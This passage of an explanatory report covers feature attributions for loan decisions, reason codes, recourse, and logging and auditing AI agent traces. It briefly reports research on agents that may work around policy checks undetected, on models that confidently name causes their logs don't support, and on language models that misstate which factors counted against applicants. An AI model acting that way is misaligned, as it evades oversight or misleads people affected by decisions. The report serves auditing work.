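Measuring the slope only at the input's final value could miss an important feature. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, the output 1 − e^(−5x) rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1, but at x = 1 the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.034. Integrated gradients attributes the whole 0.993 to x.

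If the loan formula accepted fractions, its slope for D would be 20 + 30L. L averages one half along the line from no flags to both, so D gets 35 and L gets 25, the same as before. The methods don't always agree. For the cube of x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 5, x₂ = 1 and a reference case of zero, Sundararajan and Najmi report that integrated gradients gives 180 and 36 while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. Integrated gradients needs one gradient calculation per step along the line, often a few hundred. It doesn't work on tree ensembles, whose output jumps and has no useful slope.

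### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world. To measure one input's effect, an analyst should therefore set that input and leave the others alone. Typing a different card balance into the lender's program doesn't change the debt figure it receives, so the analyst should draw values for the absent features from the population regardless of the known ones. In their simplest example, a program returns the first of two identical inputs and ignores the second, yet the conditional version splits the credit equally. They conclude that SHAP's approximation is right and its official definition wrong, and they warn against "improving" the software by estimating the conditional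 values more accurately.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes, trained on data from 442 patients. The model used three of ten features, but the conditional version gave credit to all ten. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a feature it is supposed to ignore. Continuous features cause another problem. If no two patients share an exact value, any one feature identifies the patient, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders then gives every feature the same attribution. Counting patients with similar values as matches reduces this problem, but someone has to decide how similar the values must be.

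Crediting a feature that the model doesn't use can still be informative. Kumar and colleagues describe the view that a feature matters if it carries information that the model uses through other features. An auditor looking for proxies for race may want to see this. But Kumar and colleagues call the choice between giving such credit and withholding it a "catch-22", because both approaches have serious faults.

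The conditional version depends on which columns the analysis includes. If the lender leaves out U, the conditional values are 21.25 for D and 16.25 for L. Including U lowers the value for D to 10 and raises the value for L to 17.5. A lender could therefore move the missed payment to the top of the list by adding a column the model never uses.

Like permutation importance, the interventional version depends on how the model scores applicants who don't exist. Replacing D with 2D − U leaves every real score unchanged, but the applicant's interventional attributions become 42.5 for D, 16.25 for L and −21.25 for U, as if nearly full cards had counted in the applicant's favor. The conditional values don't change, because they come only from real combinations. *RelShap* (2026) describes a similar test with a loan model in which age determines a second feature, life stage. For real applicants, only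 age affected the output. As the researchers made impossible combinations matter more, Kernel SHAP increasingly gave life stage the larger attribution. Conditional SHAP was less sensitive but still ranked life stage first for a substantial share of applicants.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) replied to Kumar and colleagues that each kind of attribution is right for a different purpose. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of attribution. They then set up to ten features to their average values, starting with the highest ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was almost certain to happen because, in a linear model, a feature's interventional attribution equals the change from setting that feature to its average. The reasoning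 behind the test, that a refused applicant needs to know what this bank's model uses, is more persuasive than the result.

The conditional version did better in their second experiment. They took real gene measurements from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also assigned importance to genes the model had dropped. This is useful to a biologist choosing genes to test, who wants to learn about the disease rather than which genes one model arbitrarily kept. However, the interventional version did about as well on a model that spreads its weight over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

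The interventional version seems the better default for explaining a refusal, provided the lender checks for closely related features. Sarpong and Commey recommend using interventional TreeSHAP for tabular models and discussing the conditional version when one column depends on another. Grouping such columns can also remove the conflict between the two versions. If the lender treats D and U as one feature, always taking both from the same person, both versions give 21.25 to the pair and 16.25 to the missed payment. The results are the same for the model with 2D − U. Most real features overlap only partly, so the analyst has to decide which ones to group.

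### Objections to both versions

Kumar and colleagues raise some objections that apply even when features are independent. They single out the additivity axiom, which game theorists have called "mathematically convenient" and less innocuous than the other axioms. It suits a model that adds up separate effects. But if a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, even when one value is far larger than the rest.

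An attribution differs from a counterfactual explanation, which is a statement of what would have had to differ for the decision to change. In the loan model, the interaction is split equally, so the attributions don't match the effect of removing D or L. Against the applicant with no flags, D gets 35 points and L gets 25, but removing D would lower the score by 50 and removing L would lower it by 40. Attributions can even mislead about the direction of a change. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score equal to 2 − (x − 1)², where higher is better and the average is 0. Someone with x = 1 has a score of 2, and x gets an attribution of +2. This person might try to raise x further, but that would lower the score, which is already at its maximum.

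Huang and Marques-Silva make a broader objection to Shapley values. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. They show that even exact Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant features, give none to relevant ones, and rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

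One of their examples works like a lending rule that approves employees with an adequate salary and self-employed people with adequate profits. Suppose an employee with a low salary also has adequate profits from a side business. Being an employee with a low salary is enough for the rule to refuse the loan, so profits are irrelevant. If every combination of the three features is equally likely and approval counts as 1, the Shapley values are −3/8 for salary, −1/4 for employment and +1/8 for profits.

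The +1/8 is calculated correctly. It comes from comparing the applicant with a population in which half the people are self-employed, for whom good profits would count. But someone who asks which facts settled this refusal has no use for that comparison, and an explanation that mentions profits could confuse them. This objection applies to both the interventional and conditional versions, which give the same result here because the features are independent.

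One objection to this criticism was that its examples were isolated, but *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no models with any number of inputs. Another was that other definitions of Shapley values exist. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that the critics used the well-established definition from Lundberg and Lee. The later *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problems to the choice of v(S), not to Shapley's rule, and proposes changes to the SHAP software that remove some of them.

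*Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of model, so no known method is fast in every case. A measure that gives zero to exactly the irrelevant features would reveal which features are relevant, so it cannot be fast in every case either unless P = NP. For a lender with a large ensemble, TreeSHAP's speed is a practical reason to accept a measure that sometimes gets relevance wrong.

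### What a report of attributions has to state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who reports attributions. No standards body has adopted it. The right-hand column shows the checklist completed for the loan model.

| Item | Entry for the loan model |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Version of the formula; the risk score, for one applicant |
| 2. Features, grouping and display | D, L and U separately; points with their signs |
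| 3. Baseline | All applicants, average score 32.5 |
| 4. Meaning of "absent" | Interventional |
| 5. Path or choice of groups | All eight groups of features |
| 6. Axioms | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity all hold |
| 7. Approximation | None; otherwise the number of samples, the random seed and the likely error |
| 8. Sanity check | Whether the attributions change when someone scrambles the model's parameters or training data |
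| 9. Faithfulness and stability | At least one measurement of each |
| 10. Known failures | D and U are identical in the data; D and L interact |

The first item, the output being explained, is easy to overlook. If the lender explains the decision instead of the score, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, the average is 0.25 and the applicant's attributions are 0.375 for D and 0.375 for L. Debts no longer rank first, because a refusal requires both flags. Similarly, attributions for a boosted-tree model may explain either a probability or the raw score behind it, depending on the software.

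The first four items define what the number means. Depending on these, a lender could truthfully attribute 50, 35, 21.25, 10 or 0 points to the applicant's debts for the same model and application. Items 5 to 7 let someone else reproduce the number, and the last three give reasons to trust or doubt it.

The checklist can fit in one paragraph, as Sarpong and Commey show for an illustrative credit-risk model. The model is a boosted-tree ensemble with 14 features, and they explain its probability of default using interventional TreeSHAP with 1,000 reference rows from the training data. Under "known failures", they disclose that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 and that the method understates their joint effect.

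## Turning a score into reasons a person can use

US lenders usually send refused applicants a notice with a few short reasons rather than a table of attributions. How a lender derives those reasons from the score can change which one comes first, and even a correct reason may not tell the applicant how to get the loan.

### From contributions to reason codes

Lenders fill these notices with reason codes. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study by FinRegLab and Stanford researchers, point out that the codes use plainer language than feature names and can combine several narrow findings into a broader one. A lender that has attributions can produce the codes in five steps:

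1. Compute each feature's contribution to the score against a baseline.
2. Combine related features into groups.
3. Drop the groups that helped the applicant.
4. Rank the rest and keep the largest, up to four.
5. Replace each group with its stock phrase.

The limit of four comes from *Comment for 1002.9*, in which the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau interprets Regulation B, the rule on credit refusals. The bureau doesn't require a particular number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help. A lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. These steps apply only if the score caused the refusal. If an automatic rule caused it, such as one against lending to people who have declared bankruptcy, the lender has to name the factor that triggered the rule.

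The applicant's debt and card flags together contribute 21.25 points in the loan model, and the missed payment contributes 16.25, when all applicants are the baseline. The notice would read "high debt payments; recent missed payment".

Grouping features can change the order of the reasons. Suppose a model has separate features for mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late. Each adds 8 points to someone's score, while heavy debts add 20. Debts rank first if the lender lists the features separately, but late payments rank first, with 24 points, if it groups the three late-payment features.

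A group of features also doesn't show which feature to give as the reason. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) treats a card's limit, balance and utilization (the share of the limit in use) as one group because any two of them determine the third. If the group counts against an applicant, the cause could be a high balance or a low limit, and these call for different advice.

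Some features summarize others. In the loan model in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026), a past default ranked 16th of 17 features. The lender's own loan grade ranked second, and Pratama and Tseng explain that the grade already reflected the applicant's credit history. They warn that a notice omitting the past default could be accurate about the model and still mislead the applicant about the decision.

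### The two official methods and the interaction term

The CFPB describes two ways to choose the reasons, both based on the factors on which the applicant scored worst relative to other people. One compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, and the other with all applicants. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) traces these suggestions to commentary published in 1985.

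They suit a scorecard, which gives each factor its own points and adds them up. Suppose the lender replaced its formula with 10 + 35D + 25L. The four possible scores would be 10, 35, 45 and 70, so every decision would stay the same. The approved applicants closest to the threshold would be those with heavy debts and no missed payment. The refused applicant's excess points would be:

| Compared with | Debt payments | Missed payment | First reason |
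|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who just passed (45) | 35 − 35 = 0 | 25 − 0 = 25 | Missed payment |
| All applicants (average 40) | 35 − 17.5 = 17.5 | 25 − 12.5 = 12.5 | Debt payments |

The two methods disagree about the main reason even here, and the CFPB accepts both.

In the real formula, 10 + 20D + 10L + 30DL, the applicant has no separate number of points for debts, because the last 30 points belong to the combination of debts and a missed payment. The lender can count those 30 points under either factor and still follow the same official method. If it counts them as debt points, the comparison with all applicants gives 32.5 for debts and 5 for the missed payment. If it counts them as missed-payment points, the comparison gives 10 for debts and 27.5 for the missed payment.

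A lender could treat the combination as a third factor, which would rank first with 22.5 points, but the lender would have to describe it with a phrase such as "missed payment while debts were high". The Shapley rule splits the 30 points equally and gives the 21.25 and 16.25 above. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) applies this rule to refusals, using a reference applicant as the baseline. The CFPB also accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of its two official methods. Similarity is hard to check for a model with interactions, because the official methods give no single result to compare with.

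A lender also has to choose which of the people who narrowly passed to compare a refused applicant with. Sudjianto and Burakov tested this choice on simulated credit records, with a boosted-tree model that refused the riskiest fifth of applicants. They compared each of 400 refused applicants with 50 people who had narrowly passed, and repeated the exercise on five sets of data. They chose the 50 either at random or by similarity to the applicant, measured by how often the trees put both in the same final group. Switching between these two methods changed the leading reason for 32% of the refused applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less, since attributions from the fitted model and from the true risk formula agreed on the leading reason 93% of the time.

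One of these applicants had a recent, seriously late payment and was using 53% of the available card credit. Compared with the random group, late payments accounted for more than 100% of the gap in scores, and card use had a slightly negative share because that group also used 53% on average. Compared with the similar group, card use became the main reason, because everyone in that group had also paid late but their average card use was 27%. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large.

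When the applicant was compared with the random group, the age of the credit file made the second-largest contribution, even though the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. The researchers had built in an interaction that made young files less risky when card use was high. A lender would have to list "length of credit history" as a reason, because the CFPB requires lenders to give the actual reasons even when their connection to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant.

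### Testing the tools that lenders buy

The FinRegLab and Stanford study tested whether commercial tools could identify the features behind a refusal. Seven companies applied their tools to the same models, and the researchers added open-source versions of methods such as SHAP and LIME. The models ranged from a logistic regression to an XGBoost ensemble and a neural network with hundreds of features, all trained on US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017.

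Nobody knew the true reasons for each refusal, so Blattner and Spiess tested the reasons the tools gave indirectly. They improved the features a tool had named and measured how much the predicted risk of default fell, then did the same with randomly chosen features and with features closely correlated with the named ones. They also checked whether the model tended to refuse other people who resembled the applicant on the named features.

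Some tools passed these tests, but others did no better than random features. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider for the complex models. The accurate tools mostly agreed with each other once the researchers grouped related features, such as different lengths of mortgage delinquency.

The study didn't test the last step, from features to reason codes, because the data provider had hidden the features' full descriptions. Its models had also gone through much less testing and revision than a lender's own. The results come from 2023, so they are weak evidence about products on sale now, but they show that a lender can't assume a tool works just because a vendor sells it for this purpose.

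### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

Instead of dividing up the score, a counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "you would have been approved if your debt payments had been below 40% of your income". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They search for a hypothetical applicant x′ who is as close as possible to the real applicant x but gets the desired output y′:

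arg min over x′, max over λ:  λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term penalizes an output f(x′) that misses the target, and d measures the distance between the two applicants. The software raises the weight λ until the output is close enough to y′. The suggested d divides the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, then adds up the results. Without the division, a $1,000 change in income would count for far more than a change of one missed payment.

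The loan model is small enough that we can try every change. Any score below 50 is low enough, and we can measure distance by the number of flags that change. The last column shows the conditional attributions from the previous section.

| Change | New score | Decision | Conditional attribution of the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear D only | 20 | Approve | 10 |
| Clear L only | 30 | Approve | 17.5 |
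| Clear U only | 70 | Decline | 10 |

A lender that turned the conditional attributions into advice could therefore send the applicant off to pay down the wrong debt.

Two of the changes work equally well, and a model with many features can have dozens that do. The choice of d determines which one the applicant hears about. That choice is partly a judgment about what people are able to do, since one applicant may be able to repay a car loan while another can only wait. When the changes differ this much, it seems better to give the applicant more than one.

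The nearest x′ may also be impossible to reach. Nobody can become younger or undo a missed payment. Ustun, Spangher and Liu addressed this in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), where recourse means a person's ability to change the decision through their own actions. They look for the cheapest action a within a set A(x) of things that this person could do:

minimize cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

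For models that add up weighted features, a standard optimization program can find the easiest action that would change the decision or prove that none exists. In the loan model, A(x) would exclude erasing the missed payment but could include waiting, because the flag covers only the past year. The applicant could therefore reduce debt payments to 40% of income or go up to a year without missing another payment.

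This advice holds only if the model stays the same. Suppose the lender becomes more cautious and starts declining anyone who scores 30 or more. An applicant who waited for the missed payment to expire now scores 30 and is refused again, while one who reduced the debts scores 20 and gets the loan. Recommending changes that bring the score well below the threshold reduces this risk. The lender could also promise to honor its advice for a few months.

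### When fixing a true reason changes nothing

The loan applicant needs to fix only one of the two stated reasons, because the refusal required both. In many rule systems, however, each reason is enough to refuse the request by itself. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for US public housing that has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home. A language model correctly explained that the assets were too high, but if the family reduced them and reapplied, the home would still disqualify it.

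Arunkumar V had 20 language models explain denials from seven rule systems from benefit programs and computer access control. An explanation passed if some change to the facts it cited would reverse the denial. In six of the seven systems, an explanation that cited only one correct reason almost never passed when several applied. The five models from leading AI companies passed in 92% to 99% of the cases where more than one reason could apply, and the smallest open models passed in 23% to 70%. The leading models' average fell to 84% when a denial had four or more independent reasons.

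Telling the models to list every rule behind the denial raised the pass rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had started below 90%. Asking three small models what the person should change made almost no difference. The test is lenient, since it passes explanations that cite the right facts but suggest the wrong changes to them. When Arunkumar V applied the changes the three small models proposed, only 17% to 21% of their explanations got the request approved.

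Some applicants can't reverse a denial by changing their circumstances. Among benefit denials with several reasons, facts the applicant couldn't change, such as citizenship, were enough for a refusal in 45% to 86% of cases, depending on the program. These percentages count every possible combination of facts equally, so they don't show how often this happens to real applicants.

A list of reason codes looks the same whether the applicant has to fix one of the problems listed, has to fix all of them, or can't fix any. Adding a sentence to explain which is true would make the list much more useful.

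### Language models that summarize attributions

Pratama and Tseng built and audited a system in which a language model turns attributions into a readable explanation. They trained an ensemble on public data on about 32,600 loan applications and averaged SHAP and LIME attributions. They then gave the four largest, with their directions, to Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, and instructed it to write two or three sentences mentioning at least three features.

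Pratama and Tseng checked the result for one applicant, who earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The ensemble estimated a 94% risk of default, mainly because of the size of the loan. Phi-2's explanation left out the loan size and listed the applicant's age, income, housing and business plans as the causes of the high risk. According to the attributions, age, income and the business purpose had all lowered the risk, so the explanation had the wrong direction for three of its four factors. Pratama and Tseng suggest that general patterns the model had learned about credit overrode the applicant's data.

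An audit of one applicant and one small model can't provide an error rate. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, offer better evidence. They took 100 people with unfavorable predictions from each of four datasets on credit, employment and education. Five language models explained each prediction from its three largest SHAP values, and another language model extracted the claims for comparison with the originals. The researchers checked 100 of these extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. For the credit dataset, which consists of German loans from the 1970s, the percentages of correct statements were:

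| Language model | Feature values | Direction of effect | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| Mistral Large | 90.0 | 81.0 | 72.3 |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7 | 67.8 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1 | 60.5 | 74.0 |

Even at 98% accuracy, about six of 300 statements would give the wrong direction, so up to six of the 100 letters could contain such an error. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of these and may do better.

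Across all four datasets, 86% of the errors about a feature's direction presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavorable decision. In the German data, for example, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favor, but the weaker models often described it as a problem. A lender can prevent many of these errors by removing helpful features before the language model sees the list. The lender may then have to go further down the ranking, because sometimes the three largest contributions are all helpful, and in those cases some models invented a problem.

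The errors can fall unevenly on different groups. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience was always favorable, but GPT-4o mini described it as unfavorable in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience. The model got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men. Hiding the employee's sex from the language model doesn't solve this, because the years of experience trigger the error.

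Pratama and Tseng recommend three automatic checks before a letter goes out:

- Every feature in the letter was on the list given to the language model.
- Every stated direction matches the attribution.
- The letter mentions the largest contribution.

If a letter fails the checks, the system sends a fixed template. The checks would have caught the Phi-2 letter. But they compare the text only with the attributions, so a letter that gives nearly full cards as a reason would pass if the lender used conditional attributions.

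### Why firms withhold detail

Blattner and Spiess report that lenders use broad reason codes partly because they worry about revealing their underwriting methods. In the loan model, a competing lender who learned the scores of four applicants, one for each combination of debts and missed payments, could work out the formula. Real models are much harder to copy, but exact scores and attributions still reveal more about them than a phrase like "high debt payments".

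Firms also worry that people will use explanations to game the system. After reading one, a loan applicant might pay off debts, which the lender may welcome, or move a balance to an account the lender can't see, which changes only the lender's data. Fraud checks are more exposed to gaming because fraudsters can often choose what the system observes. If an insurer tells a claimant that it flagged a claim because it was filed within 30 days of buying the policy, a fraudster can file the next one on day 31, though an honest claimant could use the same detail to correct a wrong date.

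Arunkumar V argues that how many reasons to disclose depends on the decision. Listing every reason for refusing access to a computer system can help an attacker probe its rules. But a person who is refused benefits and told only one of three reasons may lose months to failed applications, so full disclosure is better in that case. Loan refusals seem closer to benefit refusals when the lender can verify the facts through a credit bureau.

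Detailed attributions can also leak information about the people in the training data. In *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, Gul and Homayounvala (2026) trained an attack program to infer from a transaction's SHAP values whether it was in the fraud model's training data. The program was right 61.67% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This result is close to a worst case, because they deliberately overfitted the fraud model and trained the attack program on examples with known answers. It is still a reason to be careful about publishing full sets of attributions. A letter with four short reasons reveals far less, and a firm can send one while keeping the full attributions on file for its reviewers and supervisors.

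## Logging the steps behind a decision

A decision trace records where a lender got an applicant's data, which version of the model it ran and whether anyone checked the result. A letter with four short reasons doesn't include these facts. For a scoring system, a full trace contains the inputs and their sources, the feature values, the versions of the model and rules, the score and threshold, the rules that applied, any override, the reviewer, and the time of each step.

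### A trace for the refused applicant

The lender in the loan model might store this:

| Time, December 1, 2026 | Step | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12 | Application received | Income of $5,000 a month, from payslips |
| 10:13 | Credit report retrieved | Report number; debt payments of $2,250 a month; payment missed on August 14, 2026; card balances at 91% of the limit |
| 10:13 | Features computed | Feature program 3.2; D = 1, L = 1, U = 1 |
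| 10:14 | Model run | Loan model 2.1; score of 70 |
| 10:14 | Rules applied | Rule set 9; threshold of 50; rule 2, decline |
| 12:00 | Review | Employee 118 confirmed the refusal; no override |
| 12:05 | Notice sent | "High debt payments; recent missed payment" |

This log is enough to settle many disputes. If the applicant says the August payment arrived on time, the lender knows which credit report to check. If engineers later find an error in feature program 3.2, they can search for every decision that depended on that program.

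The trace doesn't show why the model adds 30 points for the combination of heavy debts and a missed payment. The lender settled that when it built version 2.1, so any explanation is in the development documents. The trace also doesn't show whether a different input would have changed the result. To find out, someone has to run version 2.1 again with that input changed. An employee number identifies the reviewer but doesn't show how carefully that person read the file. Recording when the reviewer opened the file would help, because it would show whether they confirmed a refusal after, say, four seconds, which is too short for a careful review.

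### Rule paths in decision engines

Many companies keep thresholds and business rules in a decision engine, a program that lets staff edit the rules without rewriting the surrounding software. OMG, an industry consortium, publishes a standard format for such rules, *Decision Model and Notation* (DMN, 2024). A DMN diagram links each decision to the inputs and earlier decisions it needs. Red Hat's *Decision Model and Notation (DMN)* explains that another application can call a set of these decisions as a service.

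The rules themselves often take the form of a table. As Silver, in *DMN*, describes it, each row is a rule, each input cell is a condition, and a hyphen means that the input doesn't matter. Suppose the lender also refuses anyone with a bankruptcy on file:

| Rule | Bankruptcy on file | Risk score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | - | Decline |
| 2 | - | 50 or more | Decline |
| 3 | - | Below 50 | Approve |

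The rule path is the list of rows that the engine applied to reach the result. For the applicant, it contains only rule 2. This is a faithful account of the last step, because the engine did apply that row, but it does not explain the score of 70.

When more than one row matches, a setting called the hit policy determines what the engine does. Under a "first" policy, it applies the highest matching row. Someone with a bankruptcy and a score of 70 matches rules 1 and 2, but a log of only the applied rule would show the bankruptcy and omit the score. Like the family applying for public housing, that person could resolve the only recorded reason and still be refused. A lender can avoid this by logging every matching row.

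### Nested spans in an agent's trace

An AI agent chooses its own steps, so its trace also needs the prompts, the documents it retrieved, its tool calls and their results, and the permissions and approvals behind each action. Engineers usually store these as spans. A span records one operation's name, start and end times, and other details. It also holds the identifier of the span that started it, so software can display the whole run as a tree.

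Suppose the lender has an agent that assembles the application file and calls the scoring program. It hands the payslips to a second agent. The tree might look like this:

```
invoke_agent loan_file
    chat model-a
    execute_tool get_credit_report
    invoke_agent income_check
        retrieval payslips
        chat model-a
    execute_tool score_application
    chat model-a
```

The span names follow the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardizes monitoring data. According to documentation from the monitoring company Honeycomb, a "chat" span covers one call to a language model and an "execute_tool" span one use of a tool. When one agent calls another, Honeycomb advises that the caller create the span for the handoff and the called agent create the spans for its own work. An auditor can then see that the first agent delegated the income check.

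OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still unfinished. Version 1.40 added retrieval spans and version 1.41 added workflow spans, according to the database company Greptime (2026). With version 1.42, OpenTelemetry moved the generative AI part to a separate repository, according to the software vendor TrueFoundry. On December 4, 2026, everything there still had the status "Development", which means that field names can change, according to *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* by the developer Holloran (2026). Companies are adopting the format anyway. In October, Anthropic's Claude platform began exporting traces in this format as a public beta, according to *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026).

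The default settings leave out most of what a loan reviewer would want. Recording prompts, model outputs and the arguments of tool calls is optional, and Holloran notes that the standard setting records no content. The lender's trace would show that the agent called the credit report tool and how long the call took, but not whose report it requested. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a version of the conventions from before the move, also lists no field for a person's approval of an action. A lender can add its own field, but other companies' software won't recognize it.

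A log can show which agent acted without showing that it was allowed to. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, counts permissions as recorded only if the log contains the information that determined whether the action was allowed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a tool history that shows an agent sent a message but may not show which request authorized the recipient, which company policy allowed the message or who can retract it. Someone handling a complaint needs this information, even though developers can debug the agent without it.

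### Gaps in the log

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, distinguish between recording that an action happened and recording enough to reconstruct it. If a log records a database call but omits the query and the data it returned, an auditor knows the call happened but can't reconstruct it. They also describe an agent that tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or worked around it.

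A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If the lender requires an employee to approve every refusal but its log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell whether the lender followed the rule. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* when they tested rules such as "no deletion without earlier approval" on three public collections of recorded agent runs. The collections rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the tests mostly flagged risky types of action. Researchers built these collections to study attacks on agents, and a bank's own logs may be more complete.

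Direct measurements of company logs are hard to find. Nian and colleagues say that retries, approvals and handoffs are often missing from logs, but they support this with a count of 617 security flaws found in six open-source agent projects, which is only indirect evidence about logging.

A missing log entry is also ambiguous. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) describes a workflow in which every service keeps running while one data transfer silently drops events. Error rates stay low, and the operator works with incomplete data. If the lender's trace has no override, either nobody overrode the decision or the override never reached the log. A required entry, such as "no override" in the table above, removes the ambiguity.

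### Finding the faulty step

An agent's run can have hundreds of steps and fail because of one early mistake. Tracing that mistake by hand takes a lot of work, and different people reach different answers, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). Researchers have therefore tested whether language models can trace it.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) generated 312 traces, 216 of which contained a known fault. In each faulty run, one component chose a valid reference to the wrong record, and later steps worked correctly on that record. The lender's agent would make the same kind of mistake if it chose the credit file of someone with the same name as the applicant, and the features and score would then be correct for that other person.

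With full traces, all five models detected nearly every failure, and the best two found the faulty step 97.2% of the time. When the traces kept only the basic fields that fit OpenTelemetry's conventions, the models still detected nearly every failure but found the faulty step at most 0.5% of the time. They almost always picked the later step where the damage became visible. The basic fields omitted what the agent had chosen, so a company that turns on content recording would keep more of the evidence.

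Removing only the content of the agent's choices from the full traces reduced the success rate to zero for every model. A better model wouldn't solve this, because the faulty traces came in pairs that differed only in where the mistake occurred. Without the choices' content, the two traces in a pair were identical, so nobody could have got more than half of the faulty traces right.

Zhu and Pu also used identical pairs to test whether the models would admit that the evidence was insufficient. The table shows how often they named a single cause anyway:

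| Model | Faulty step found, full trace | Unsupported cause named | Same, when told to rule out alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.3% | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 33.8% | 100% | 100% |

A company that uses a language model to investigate complaints could therefore get a confident answer that its log doesn't support.

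The decisive step is harder to find in real failures than in these artificial ones. The researchers gave the same models 218 traces from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a collection of failed runs from three public agent systems. The models found the decisive step 9.6% to 24.3% of the time with full traces, and never when the content was removed.

### Replaying a decision

To replay a decision, the lender runs the same steps on the same inputs and checks that the result is the same. For the loan model, it has to store:

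- the inputs as they were at the time, because a link to a credit file may later lead to a corrected version
- the program that computed the features
- the model, the rule set and the threshold
- the date that the calculation used

It is easy to forget to log the date. L covers missed payments in the past year. If an auditor replays the decision in September 2027 and the program uses the current date, the missed payment from August 2026 no longer counts. L becomes 0, the score is 30, and the replay wrongly suggests that the lender should have approved the loan.

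To reproduce the stated reasons, the lender also needs the attribution method, the baseline data and any random seed. If it had since switched from interventional to conditional attributions, the missed payment could rank above the debts.

Even a complete record may not be enough to reproduce a language model's output. The model usually chooses each piece of text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and a seed fixes the random numbers. OpenTelemetry has fields for both, but describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result. One reason results can differ is that a hosting company's servers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in the group can slightly change how the arithmetic rounds.

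The provider may also change or withdraw the model. The conventions have separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, because a request for "gpt-4" might go to a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613". The second field is reliable only if the provider reports the version reliably. Zhu and Pu excluded one hosted model, GLM-5.2, because the identity it returned varied between requests. When they repeated part of their experiment three times with the other models, individual answers varied more than the overall pattern did.

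A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep the exact model file and control the software. With a hosted model, it can still feed the model's stored answer into the later steps and check that they handled it correctly. It can also send the original prompt 100 times while the model remains available. If 98 runs lead to the same decision, the original was typical of the model, but if only 55 do, the model could easily have decided differently. For a loan, the safest arrangement is probably to have the agent collect the data and a fixed formula calculate the score, because the lender can always run the formula again.

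### Detecting changes to the log

A trace is weak evidence if the company can quietly edit it. Suppose an employee refused someone who scored 30 and, after a complaint, changes the stored score to 70. A hash chain can expose the change. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a piece of data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different code. Each entry's hash is computed from the entry and the hash before it:

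hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

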